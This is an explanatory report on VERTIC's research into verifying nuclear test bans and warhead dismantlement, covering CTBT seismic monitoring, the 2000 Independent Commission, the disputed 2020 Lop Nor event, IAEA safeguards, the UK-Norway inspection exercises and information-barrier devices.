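# VERTIC's work on nuclear arms control and warhead dismantlement verification

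## VERTIC and the monitoring of nuclear tests and materials

VERTIC is a London charity that studies how to tell whether states are keeping their international agreements. It began in 1986 as the Verification Technology Information Centre, and the initials now stand for Verification Research, Training and Information Centre. Its founders set out to examine whether a ban on all nuclear tests, then only a proposal, could be verified, according to Trevor Findlay, who directed VERTIC around the turn of the century. He described this aim in *Verifiability of the CTBT* (Findlay, 2000), an article on VERTIC's best-known test-ban study.

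VERTIC does research, trains officials, advises governments and occasionally demonstrates a method itself, but it has no power to inspect anything. Foundations, governments and other organisations fund the work, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's profile of the centre, *Verification Research, Training and Information Centre*. Some of these governments have a stake in the findings, so it matters who paid for a given study.

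### What verification is for

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The VERTIC brief *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009) describes its two basic objectives as detecting breaches and deterring them by creating a risk of detection.

Most nuclear verification goes back to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition, and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or to help non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire them. Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to receive or make nuclear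 weapons, or to seek help in making them. Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and prescribes no method of checking.

The first two articles make the third harder to carry out. When a nuclear-weapon state dismantles warheads, other states will want proof. Some of the inspectors may come from countries that must not learn how to build a warhead, and the host must not teach them.

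Missiles and nuclear tests are easier to monitor than warheads. Satellites can photograph silos and count submarines, and a nuclear test sends seismic waves across a continent. A warhead fits in a lorry, is kept inside guarded buildings and has a secret design. In VERTIC's *Science*, an essay on technical cooperation between states, Andreas Persbo, a later director, concluded that satellites and other national sensors can follow delivery vehicles, but only inspectors inside the plant can verify the dismantlement of a warhead. VERTIC started with the easier problem of monitoring tests and took up warhead dismantlement in 2006, in the talks that led to the UK-Norway Initiative.

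### From a tremor to an inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in 1996 and bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. Its International Monitoring System will have 321 stations when complete: 170 to record seismic waves, 11 to detect sound in the oceans, 60 to detect low-frequency sound in the air and 80 to sample the air for radioactive particles. Sixteen laboratories support the air-sampling stations. Monitoring for underground tests, the most important case, starts with the seismic stations.

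The ground is always moving, so a seismic station has to pick signals out of noise. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes the standard method. Software keeps a short-term and a long-term running average of the ground's motion and logs an arrival when the ratio of short to long exceeds a threshold. Many stations are arrays, groups of instruments spread over a few kilometres whose recordings the software adds together. Sensitivity increases at best with the square root of the number of instruments, so an array of sixteen can detect signals down to a quarter of the strength that a single instrument needs.

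Waves from one source reach different stations at different times. To locate the source, computers at the International Data Centre in Vienna search for the single place, depth and time that would account for a set of arrivals. Arrays help by showing the direction a wave came from. The centre sends member states automatic lists of events one, four and six hours behind real time. Analysts then correct the lists and issue a reviewed bulletin.

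An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces mostly compressional waves. An earthquake is a slip along a fault and produces relatively stronger shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Many earthquakes also start far deeper than anyone can drill. The data centre screens out events that look natural, using criteria cautious enough that a nuclear explosion should not be screened out. Coxhead and Jepsen regard this sorting as the main day-to-day work of the test ban, because tremors the size of a small nuclear test occur many times a day and smaller ones are even more frequent.

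Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, so the monitoring system relies on air samplers to tell the difference. Aust, Asada and colleagues (2008), in *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, explain that each sampler draws at least 500 cubic metres of air an hour through a paper filter for a day, after which a detector measures gamma rays from the material caught. Other equipment traps xenon, a gas that seeps out of an underground cavity more readily than dust because it reacts with almost nothing. A station at Yellowknife in Canada recorded xenon consistent with North Korea's 2006 test, but a test that leaks nothing leaves no such evidence.

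**Yield.** Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its magnitude. One published formula, for explosions in hard rock at the former Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, is

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the body-wave magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons, a kiloton being the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. One kiloton gives a magnitude of 4.45. In the other direction, take an event of magnitude 4.0, which is roughly the level above which Kitov finds the reviewed bulletin complete for the region around China's test site at Lop Nor. Then log₁₀ *Y* = (4.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −0.6, and the yield comes out at about 0.25 kilotons, or 250 tons. The formula assumes an explosion packed tightly into hard rock. Loose, dry rock absorbs more of the energy, and the same magnitude there would mean a larger bomb.

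The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the monitoring network but has no mandate to judge whether a state has broken the treaty. Member states decide that. A state that suspects a violation can first ask the other state for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, or it can immediately request an on-site inspection. An inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council. Up to 40 inspectors may then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for as long as 130 days. They would look first for cracked ground, equipment, radioactive gas and the small aftershocks of a collapsing cavity, and later use radar and magnetic surveys to find the cavity. Ideally, they would finish by drilling into it for a sample.

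Coxhead and Jepsen expected states to use this right more readily than similar rights in other treaties, which have mostly gone unused. Several stations in different countries would normally have recorded the event, so nobody could dismiss the request as fabricated for political reasons. This argument is strong for a one-kiloton test but weaker for very small events, which only one or two stations may record.

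All of this depends on the treaty entering into force. In *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a VERTIC paper funded by the British Foreign Office, Chalmers and Wingo (2024) examined the request for an explanation, the step that governments had prepared least. From disputes under the chemical and biological weapons conventions, they concluded that a formal request is very public and open to misuse, and that states build confidence more easily in private. They proposed that nuclear-armed states start now with voluntary declarations about their old test sites and visits to them.

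### VERTIC's seismic project

Before there was a treaty, VERTIC tried the first of these steps on its own. China exploded a nuclear device under Lop Nor at 3 a.m. British time on 5 October 1993. Three hours later, VERTIC announced the test, giving a range for the yield, the location, the orientation of the shaft and a political comment.

The investigators, Vipin Gupta and Philip McNab, worked without instruments or secret data. Their computer received a bulletin from the US National Earthquake Information Service every half hour, and their program set off an air-raid siren if the bulletin listed an event at the Chinese site. Commercial satellite pictures showed the site's layout.

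VERTIC concluded that a global seismic network, using only openly available data, could monitor explosions above a few kilotons at known test sites. The team knew where to look and had satellite images of the site before the explosions. The project did not show that the method would have detected a test at an unexpected location or one of a few hundred tons.

There is little doubt that the test took place. The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR had been running its own experiment to monitor the site for several days beforehand, and its paper *The Lop Nor nuclear explosion of 5 October 1993* (1993) compares the test with a large earthquake and its aftershocks in the same province three days earlier. Gupta later refined the use of satellite pictures. *Locating nuclear explosions at the Chinese test site near Lop Nor* (Gupta, 1995) combined them with the arrival times of distant seismic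 waves to locate 21 Chinese tests, and measured the errors in the purely seismic estimates. VERTIC itself is the source of the claim that it was the first small non-governmental group to show what open data could do.

### The Independent Commission of 2000

In October 1999 the United States Senate voted against ratifying the test ban, partly because of doubts about verification. Days before the vote, newspapers had reported leaked intelligence that Russia had carried out small tests undetected. Findlay wrote that many observers, including VERTIC, were exasperated at how little time the senators had spent on the technical questions and how many false claims had gone unanswered.

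VERTIC responded by setting up the Independent Commission on the Verifiability of the CTBT, which had 14 members from 11 countries and was chaired by Findlay. The members had to judge whether the treaty was verifiable while the monitoring network was incomplete, and whether it would be once the network was finished. They were also to consider all available means of monitoring, including satellites, national systems and thousands of scientific seismometers outside the treaty. They started drafting by e-mail in August 2000 and met only once, in London on 26 and 27 October, where they agreed the final text. VERTIC wanted the text published before the American elections in November.

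They found that explosions of a kiloton, and in some cases far smaller ones, would be detected with high confidence in any environment. The unfinished network could already do better in parts of central Eurasia. They declined to put a percentage on the chance of detection.

There is some reason to question the commission's independence. Three American foundations funded it, along with the British and German governments, both of which had already ratified the treaty. Some commissioners came from the treaty's own secretariat, and none came from a developing country. VERTIC did bring in Herbert Huppert, a Cambridge scientist proposed by the Royal Society, as an outside auditor. The best support for the findings came two years later, when the US National Academy of Sciences, working separately, also arrived at a detection threshold of one kiloton for tests carried out without special efforts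 to hide them.

The harder objection is that a tester might make that effort. A bomb set off in the middle of a large underground cavity sends much weaker waves through the rock because the air cushions the blow, an effect called decoupling. According to a later Academy report from 2012, cited by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the largest reduction in apparent yield on record was by a factor of 70, in a salt dome, while a factor of 20 to 40 is more likely in hard rock. At a factor of 70, a one-kiloton test looks like one of 14 tons.

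The Commission replied that the whole operation would be difficult. The tester would have to dig the cavity and remove the spoil without satellites detecting it, keep every worker quiet, correctly predict how much the cavity would muffle the explosion, and let no gas escape. By Kitov's figures, a one-kiloton test needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and hard rock tends to leak gas through its cracks. The commissioners thought that even an experienced nuclear power would find this hard and that a newcomer would be unlikely to manage it.

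In its 2002 study, the Academy broadly agreed, and estimated that the largest explosion a state could confidently hide from a complete network was one or two kilotons. The Commission had dismissed the idea of hiding a test inside another event, for lack of a credible example. The Academy, however, thought a large mining blast could mask a nuclear explosion of up to about a tenth of the blast's size, though blasts that big are rare and would draw attention.

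Nobody claimed that the treaty's monitoring could detect every test, so the dispute is about how much a state could gain from tests below the threshold. According to the 2012 report, explosions under 100 tons are useful for safety tests and simple low-yield designs, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve its implosion weapons. That is a real gain for a country that already has the bomb. Persbo responded in a 2017 journal article, summarised in VERTIC's *Andreas Persbo published in The Nonproliferation Review* (2017), that the system should make cheating costly.

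### The treaty in 2026

The network is nearly finished. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 stations had been certified by the end of 2025, and work had not started on 13. Much of the older equipment has outlived its design life, and replacing it has become a bigger concern than building the last stations.

The treaty is no closer to entering into force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) lists 188 signatures as of October 2026, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) gives 179 ratifications as of a month earlier. The treaty can take effect only when it has been ratified by all 44 states on a list of those that had nuclear reactors when negotiators wrote the text, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification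 in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of muffling its explosions to conceal them. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing, which President Trump had threatened the previous October. The CTBTO (2026) responded the same day that its network had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a second American official, Christopher Yeaw, later described a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nor, recorded 720 kilometres away in Kazakhstan, and said he was almost certain it was a single explosion.

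A further statement from the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small events near the site, twelve seconds apart. The network can identify a test of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that, so the data could not establish their cause. NORSAR also found a signal. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as in an explosion, but a natural earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the charge.

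Under the formula for hard rock, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 5 tons, though this estimate is rough because the formula is based on much larger explosions. If a cavity in rock had muffled the blast by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be between 110 and 220 tons. The American account is therefore physically possible, but the event could also have been a small earthquake. When NPR asked Yeaw whether he had evidence beyond the public seismic readings, he declined to say (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

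Kitov reprocessed three days of the network's data for the region with a more sensitive method, which matches incoming signals against recordings of past events. He found 30 candidate events where the official bulletin had one. They clustered at certain hours and in places with a history of activity, which suggests that most were mining blasts. No analyst has yet reviewed them. The record below the official threshold contains so many signals that finding one there proves little.

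If the treaty had been in force in 2020, an inspection might have settled the matter, but it would not have been easy. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, and a square inspection area of 1,000 square kilometres, the most the treaty allows, is only about 32 kilometres on a side. By 2026, the aftershocks and radioactive xenon would have been gone for years.

Preparations still continue. A full-scale practice inspection, the third after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, was due to run in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November with about 250 experts, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn what a muffled nuclear test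 looks like. The Arms Control Association is urging nuclear-armed states to agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites. Chalmers and Wingo made a similar appeal in 2024.

### Safeguards on nuclear material

A state needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium before it can test a nuclear weapon. Article III of the NPT therefore requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

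The method resembles a bank audit. Each plant forms one or more accounting areas, and the operator records all material that enters or leaves. From time to time the operator measures everything on hand. Suppose an area opens the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. The books should show 110 kilograms. If the measured stock is 109.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Some gap is normal, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. The inspectors have to decide whether error can explain the gap, and they compare it with 8 kilograms, the amount of plutonium from which the IAEA assumes a state could make a first bomb.

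This comparison fails at a large plant. A one per cent error on 800 kilograms is already 8 kilograms, and the biggest reprocessing plants handle several tonnes a year. So besides checking the accounts, inspectors count and weigh items, measure their radiation, send samples to a laboratory, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. States that have accepted an additional protocol also give the agency more information and wider access, so that it can look for undeclared activities.

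VERTIC has had staff working on IAEA safeguards, including a senior researcher who led that part of its programme. Its test-ban papers discuss safeguards mainly as a contrast with the test ban. Chalmers and Wingo note that IAEA inspectors report a breach to their director general, who must pass it to the agency's Board of Governors. A state that suspects its neighbour can therefore rely on a professional judgement, whereas under the test ban it has to form its own. Safeguards information also stays confidential, while every test-ban member receives the raw data.

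Material accounting is hard to apply to warheads. The NPT does not require nuclear-weapon states to put their military stocks under safeguards. The method also depends on knowing the amount and composition of the plutonium in an object, which these states keep secret for their warheads.

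## Inspecting a dismantlement: the UK-Norway exercises

Inspectors who are not allowed to measure a warhead's plutonium can try to follow the warhead through the plant where it is taken apart. They check it on arrival, seal its container, guard the doors while the host's staff work, and check what comes out. If nobody could have swapped or altered it along the way, the inspectors have an unbroken chain of custody. Britain and Norway tried this in three exercises between 2008 and 2010.

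### How the Initiative began

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds Britain's warheads, began studying disarmament verification after a defence review in 1998. Britain presented the findings to the NPT review conference in 2005 and said it was interested in working with other states. Norway responded, and in 2006 it set up a group of arms control experts, who reviewed the British studies and had reservations about them.

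In *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, VERTIC's 2010 report on the Initiative, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo summarise the reviewers' criticisms. The reviewers thought the British scientists had sometimes considered which techniques were available instead of which ones inspectors would need. They also thought the studies neglected the people involved, who might misuse an instrument or come to trust the other side. They recommended simple, familiar equipment that either party could take apart.

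In late 2006 the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, the UK Ministry of Defence and VERTIC started a technical exchange between the two countries. Early in 2007 the radiation authority and three other Norwegian institutes (the Institute for Energy Technology, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and NORSAR) met the ministry, AWE and VERTIC. The two governments believed that no nuclear-weapon state had worked with a non-nuclear-weapon state in this field before. This account comes from their joint paper for the next review conference, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010).

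The partners chose to research information barriers and managed access. An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Managed access means letting people without security clearance into a sensitive site under agreed rules that protect its secrets. The British defence ministry and the Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the work, according to Høibråten's *NWS and NNWS* (2011).

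### The independent observer

VERTIC was the Initiative's independent observer. It built none of the equipment and played neither host nor inspector. *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009) lists its three tasks: advising the partners on how to proceed and on precedents from other treaties, explaining the work to the public, and assessing whether the project was meeting its goals. Because VERTIC also advised the partners, it was assessing a project it had helped to shape.

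The Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, paid for VERTIC's 2010 report, but VERTIC's general funders at the time included the British Foreign Office, the Norwegian foreign ministry and the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority. The Norwegian ministry also funded the Initiative, and the radiation authority took part in it. Andreas Persbo, who edited the report, had co-written one of the Norwegian reviews in 2007. Des Browne, Britain's defence secretary when the Initiative began, wrote the preface.

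These ties are a reason to discount the report's praise. Its criticisms deserve more weight, because VERTIC had no obvious interest in making them, and some go further than the governments' own paper.

### Torland and Luvania

The NPT forbade Britain to show Norwegian scientists how to dismantle a real warhead, so the planners swapped the roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-weapon state, and Britain played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons. They held the exercise at a Norwegian nuclear site, which they made to look like a weapons laboratory using features that any such complex might have.

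In the story, Torland declared that it would dismantle its last ten Odin gravity bombs and invited Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one. The Odin was a mock-up of a 30-kiloton plutonium bomb. The inspectors had to track its fissile core, called the pit. A radioactive cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium.

The bomb would arrive in a closed container. In the first workshop, Torland's staff would take the physics package, meaning the pit and the explosives around it, out of the bomb casing. In the second, they would separate the pit from the explosives. The inspectors could not watch either step and would see only containers going in and out. Dismantlement would be complete once the pit was in a monitored store.

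Swapping roles kept both countries within the treaty, but it made the test less realistic. The Norwegian hosts knew no warhead secrets, so they had to decide for themselves what to protect. The British inspectors came from a country with decades of warhead experience, so their performance is little evidence of how inspectors without that background would cope.

### Negotiating access, December 2008

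The first visit was for familiarisation. The inspectors toured the buildings and negotiated what they would be allowed to do when they came back to monitor the dismantlement. They wanted two safeguards at every point, so that if a seal failed they could rely on something else. They pressed the hosts from the start, arguing that Luvania would accept only a plan that could withstand international scrutiny.

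Torland's team answered questions with prepared presentations, agreed to requests only "in principle" and referred difficult ones to higher authority. This caution was sensible because answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret. It is therefore safer for a host to collect all the requests before giving final approval to any.

The inspectors asked to take an information-barrier reading of the bomb outside its container, and argued that this would prove the reading came from the bomb and not from something else in the container. Torland suspected a ploy and refused. The inspectors later admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the weapon's shape and casing.

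The hosts also disagreed among themselves. Their rule was to grant access unless someone could give a security or proliferation reason against it. Cliff and colleagues write that Torland's head of security often fought the rule bitterly because he wanted the inspectors to justify each request.

The two teams produced a draft agreement, but it was too vague in several places. There was no time for another round of negotiation before the monitoring visit, so the planners filled the gaps themselves and gave the players the result as the minutes of an imaginary workshop. Many of the British players later admitted they had not read the minutes.

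### Following the bomb, June 2009

The monitoring visit lasted several days. Before the bomb arrived, the inspectors swept the dismantlement area with hand-held gamma and neutron monitors to check that Torland had not hidden any radioactive material there. They used both kinds because a shield that stops gamma rays may let neutrons through. They then took control of the few doors in use and scanned every person, tool and container going in or out, except sealed containers that Torland had declared to hold the weapon or its parts. When the work was finished, they swept the area again.

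The sweeps took a long time and could still have missed hidden items. Torland had covered some of the dismantlement tools to hide their design, and the inspectors could not seal these tools because the staff needed to use them. The covers could have concealed a shielded source or a shielded box for smuggling the pit out. The UK-Norway Initiative offered no solution and said only that the problem needed more thought.

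The inspectors put seals on containers to show whether anyone had opened them, and on the inside of the buildings to show whether anyone had taken material out by another route. Torland supplied the seals, so it could have made duplicates. To prevent a swap, the inspectors mixed ordinary glitter into an adhesive, applied it to each seal and photographed the random arrangement of the flakes, which nobody could copy. Later they photographed the seal again and compared the two pictures by blinking, or switching rapidly between them so that any difference appears to jump.

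The comparison worked well, but the seals caused trouble. Some peeled off the painted walls, and others were in places where it was hard to take a usable photograph. The weapon had to travel between buildings, but vehicles were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction. Applying and checking so many seals also took up much of the inspectors' time. Both governments thought the method might be adequate for a short period, but that over a longer one a host with a state's resources could find a way round it.

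Closed-circuit cameras were to cover ceilings and unused exits when the inspectors were away, but the players only pretended to have them. When the inspectors found some of the seals disturbed, the imaginary footage showed that an employee who knew nothing of the exercise had pulled on a door. The episode is a good argument for backing up seals with a second safeguard, but it does not show that a real camera would have caught the moment.

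**Control of the inspectors.** Torland checked the inspectors' identities and searched them with a metal detector. It took away phones and watches, issued numbered notepads and read the notes before releasing them. The plan also included a change of clothes, which the players only pretended to do. The searches were real, and even inspectors with heavy colds could not bring in tissues, because these might have picked up tiny samples of material.

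Torland had too few people to supervise the inspectors at all times. The same staff had to escort the inspectors and help them with their work, and some were unsure which job was theirs. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could take measurements of containers without supervision.

The two sides had agreed that Torland's staff would take all the measurements while the inspectors watched, but accounts differ on how far the inspectors took over. Cliff and colleagues write that, because of misunderstandings, the inspectors took all the measurements and the host lost control of a major part of the process. The governments mention only that some inspectors had the opportunity to measure unsupervised. A photograph in NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) shows a host operating the information barrier while an inspector looks on. VERTIC's claim that the inspectors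 took all the measurements therefore seems too strong, but the agreed rule was clearly not followed throughout.

After each stage, the information barrier checked the container that was supposed to hold the pit, and ordinary radiation detectors confirmed that the other containers held no radioactive material. The barrier gave a pass all four times.

### How much confidence?

Luvania's inspectors reported an unbroken chain of custody and exemplary cooperation. They had "high confidence" that the objects declared as the Odin weapon and its containers had gone through the declared process, but said more measurements and documents would have given greater assurance that the object really was an Odin bomb. Torland replied that it had protected its national security and met its non-proliferation obligations, and that the inspectors' requests had been reasonable.

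The inspectors were confident that the object that came into the plant was the one that went through it. Their finding did not cover whether the object was a genuine bomb. This question is known as the initialisation problem, and neither government claimed to have solved it.

Even the narrow finding is weaker than it sounds, because the planners had decided that nobody would try to cheat. A clean result therefore shows that the procedures could run from start to finish, but not whether they would have caught a swap. The governments acknowledged several moments when the host could have diverted material or faked an item, but doubted that a real host would take the risk, since such moments were hard to predict and unlikely to recur. That is reasonable for one bomb, but a host dismantling all ten would see the inspectors' routine many times and could plan around it.

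An American exercise of 1967, Field Test 34, did include cheating. In one trick the hosts altered equipment to give a false reading of the purity of nuclear material, and Cliff and colleagues report that inspectors detected such tampering only four per cent of the time. At that rate, a host who tried it once would have a 96 per cent chance of escaping detection, but one who tried it 20 times would have only about a 44 per cent chance (0.96²⁰) of escaping every time, if each attempt was independent. In the 2009 UK-Norway exercise, the host supplied the instruments used in the dismantlement area, and the players only pretended to check that the instruments were genuine.

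VERTIC's observers thought that Torland's openness had helped to produce the "high confidence" verdict. They judged that the inspectors could have only some confidence that the warhead had been dismantled. This is the observers' clearest disagreement with the players, and the weaknesses in the seals, escorts and instruments support VERTIC's view.

The observers also reported that custody began too late. The inspectors first met the bomb as it entered the dismantlement facility, already in its container, so only the host's papers connected it with a weapon that had been in service. Cliff and colleagues recommended starting at the storage or deployment site, ideally when the warhead comes off its missile or aircraft. Inspectors would then have independent evidence of where the warhead came from, but they would need access to operational bases, which a host is likely to guard at least as closely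 as a dismantlement plant.

### A stricter host, December 2010

The Norwegian site was not high-security, so the players had enforced security only lightly. For the next exercise the partners moved to an AWE site in Britain and took up their natural roles, with Britain as Torland and Norway as Luvania. The building was low-security, but AWE's security and facility staff set it up to imitate a weapons complex. The planners told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. They expected more confrontation and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied.

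The exercise covered only a familiarisation visit to a building where a warhead would arrive for inspection. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012) gives the timetable as a day of negotiation, a day on site and a day of review.

The Norwegians arrived expecting a full briefing and plans of the building, and wanted to confirm its location with a satellite positioning device. Torland refused to provide the plans, allow the device, or discuss how it moved its warheads. It limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors, citing rules on explosives and radiation. NORSAR notes that the limits also suited Torland's security staff, because a small group on a short visit is easier to manage.

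The two sides then discovered that they had meant different things by "facility". The inspectors thought they had 75 minutes in the room with the container, but the hosts were counting all time in the building, including the time everyone spent changing into protective clothing, which took up a good part of the visit. Once inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways.

The inspectors did manage to try a way of trusting seals that the host had supplied. They picked two sets at random from a batch that Torland offered. They took one set away and cut it up to look for tampering. The other went into a clear plastic bag, which a host was supposed to carry in full view of an inspector until the seals were applied. If Torland had doctored many of the seals, the random sample would probably have included one of them. The selection went well, but both sides lost sight of the bag at some points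 on the way, which removed much of the procedure's value.

The Norwegians completed their tasks but had low confidence in the results. They could not identify the routes material might take out of the building. Torland would not discuss how it had built the container, so they also could not judge whether a seal or radiation measurement on it would be reliable.

NORSAR compared the two sets of exercises and concluded that a cooperative host can raise inspectors' confidence. That is plausible, but the planners had changed the site, the inspectors' nationality and the strictness of the security as well as the host's attitude, so the effect of that attitude is hard to isolate. In 2010 the inspectors also never got as far as monitoring a dismantlement, and the Norwegians found it hard to inspect such an unfamiliar place, which the British inspectors of 2009 would have found easier. The exercise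 gives firmer support to the practical lesson that the parties should agree on what their terms mean and hold several visits before any real inspection.

### Experiments on trust

After the three exercises, the partners were unsure what "high confidence" meant and how a team gains or loses it. To find out, they worked with King's College London on a series of exercises for students in Norway, starting in 2013. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports six by April 2015, and slides published by Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2016) report a total of eight by November 2016.

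The researchers distinguished confidence, a judgement based on evidence, from trust, a belief that the other side means well. The two had been blurred in the earlier exercises. A state may trust its partner and still be unable to detect cheating, or distrust its partner but be sure of catching any cheating.

The students came from universities in Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. They attended lectures and a briefing on the fictional treaty, so that confusion about the rules would not distort the results, and then acted out selected parts of a dismantlement. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) describes these as tightly controlled simulations. The researchers controlled both the technical information and the human factors, and looked for effects on the inspectors' final assessment.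 They collected data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and comments during play.

*Strengthening Global Nuclear Security*, King's College London's summary of its research, reports that personal relations between hosts and inspectors influenced the technical assessment, and that a party could manage or manipulate those relations. The two governments concluded from the Initiative as a whole that inspectors gained confidence when they could isolate the pit and keep track of it, understood the plant's routines and had a helpful host. Inspectors lost confidence when the host's information was vague or inconsistent. The governments also warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust for confidence in the process.

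The data were qualitative, so they can show that such an effect exists but not how large it is. The participants were students with no real secrets to protect. The study was also not independent of the Initiative. The British and Norwegian governments paid for it, and staff from AWE and the Norwegian energy institute were among its authors. Wyn Bowen, one of the King's researchers, had sat on VERTIC's board. Another, Hassan Elbahtimy, had observed the 2008 and 2009 exercises for VERTIC, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *King's College London*. Still, the result was awkward for the sponsors, who had praised the cooperative spirit of their own exercises.

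It also raises a doubt about the 2009 verdict. Relations between the two teams had grown friendlier during that week, and the inspectors cited Torland's cooperation as one reason for their confidence. But a host who intended to cheat would have good reason to be just as friendly. King's cites a statement by an AWE specialist that AWE has since changed its research to allow for human factors at every stage of disarmament.

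## Confirming what a sealed container holds: the information barrier

An unbroken chain of custody shows that the object leaving a plant is the one that went in. To learn what the object is, inspectors have to measure it, and an open measurement can reveal more than the host is willing to share. In July 1989 American scientists placed a gamma detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a nuclear warhead on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and ran it for about 20 minutes. The readings showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, as well as signs that the uranium had once been reactor fuel. Cliff and colleagues write that most analysts think this one measurement revealed no design secrets, but that a series from different distances might have shown how far apart the weapon's two stages were. British scientists who later measured their own warheads concluded that an outsider might be able to work out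 the design from raw radiation data.

Inspectors therefore need to find out whether the container holds the declared item without seeing the underlying data. An information barrier is meant to make this possible.

### How the device works

Each radioactive material emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. In the UK-Norway device, a germanium detector turns every ray it absorbs into an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy. An electronic unit records the energies, and its software checks whether they match the material the host has declared. A green light means they match, and a red light means the material is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then immediately deletes the data, and the inspector sees only the light.

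An inspector who sees only a coloured light cannot tell a correct reading from a false one, because whoever built the device could have wired the green light to a hidden switch. The Norwegian reviewers of Britain's earlier studies had also warned that states without nuclear weapons might not trust a barrier they had not helped develop. Britain and Norway therefore agreed on a single design, from which AWE built one prototype and two of the Norwegian research institutes built another.

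They used standard commercial electronics in separate modules so that unauthorised changes would be easier to spot. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module, and they could take the removed one away to examine. Afterwards, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. According to Reistad, in *Disarmament Verification*, the project aimed to understand how two parties can build and maintain joint confidence in their equipment. Producing a detector ready for use on real warheads was never its immediate goal.

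The four passes in the June 2009 exercise meant only that the containers held cobalt-60, the stand-in for plutonium. Cobalt-60 is easier to identify because it emits two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies, while plutonium emits many, some of them weak and close together. The exercise showed that the device worked outside the laboratory, but the inspectors used it only on containers that held the source, so they did not test whether it would show red for a container that didn't.

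### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA had worked on the same problem from 1996 to 2002, in what they called the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted to put surplus weapons plutonium under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in secret shapes. After reviewing the available measurement methods, they found that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They chose an information barrier that would check three attributes, meaning properties that an object must have to pass:

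- it contains plutonium;
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.1 or less;
- the mass of plutonium is above a minimum agreed for each facility.

The second attribute separates weapons plutonium from most plutonium made in power reactors. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up, and weapon designers want little of it. A sample with 93 parts of plutonium-239 to 6 of plutonium-240 passes, with a 240-to-239 ratio of about 0.065.

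Gamma rays are enough to check the first two attributes but not the third, because plutonium is so dense that it absorbs most of the gamma rays from its own interior. The partners therefore added a neutron counter. In a Los Alamos report on a similar American system, MacArthur (2001) puts both instruments behind the barrier because either can produce classified data.

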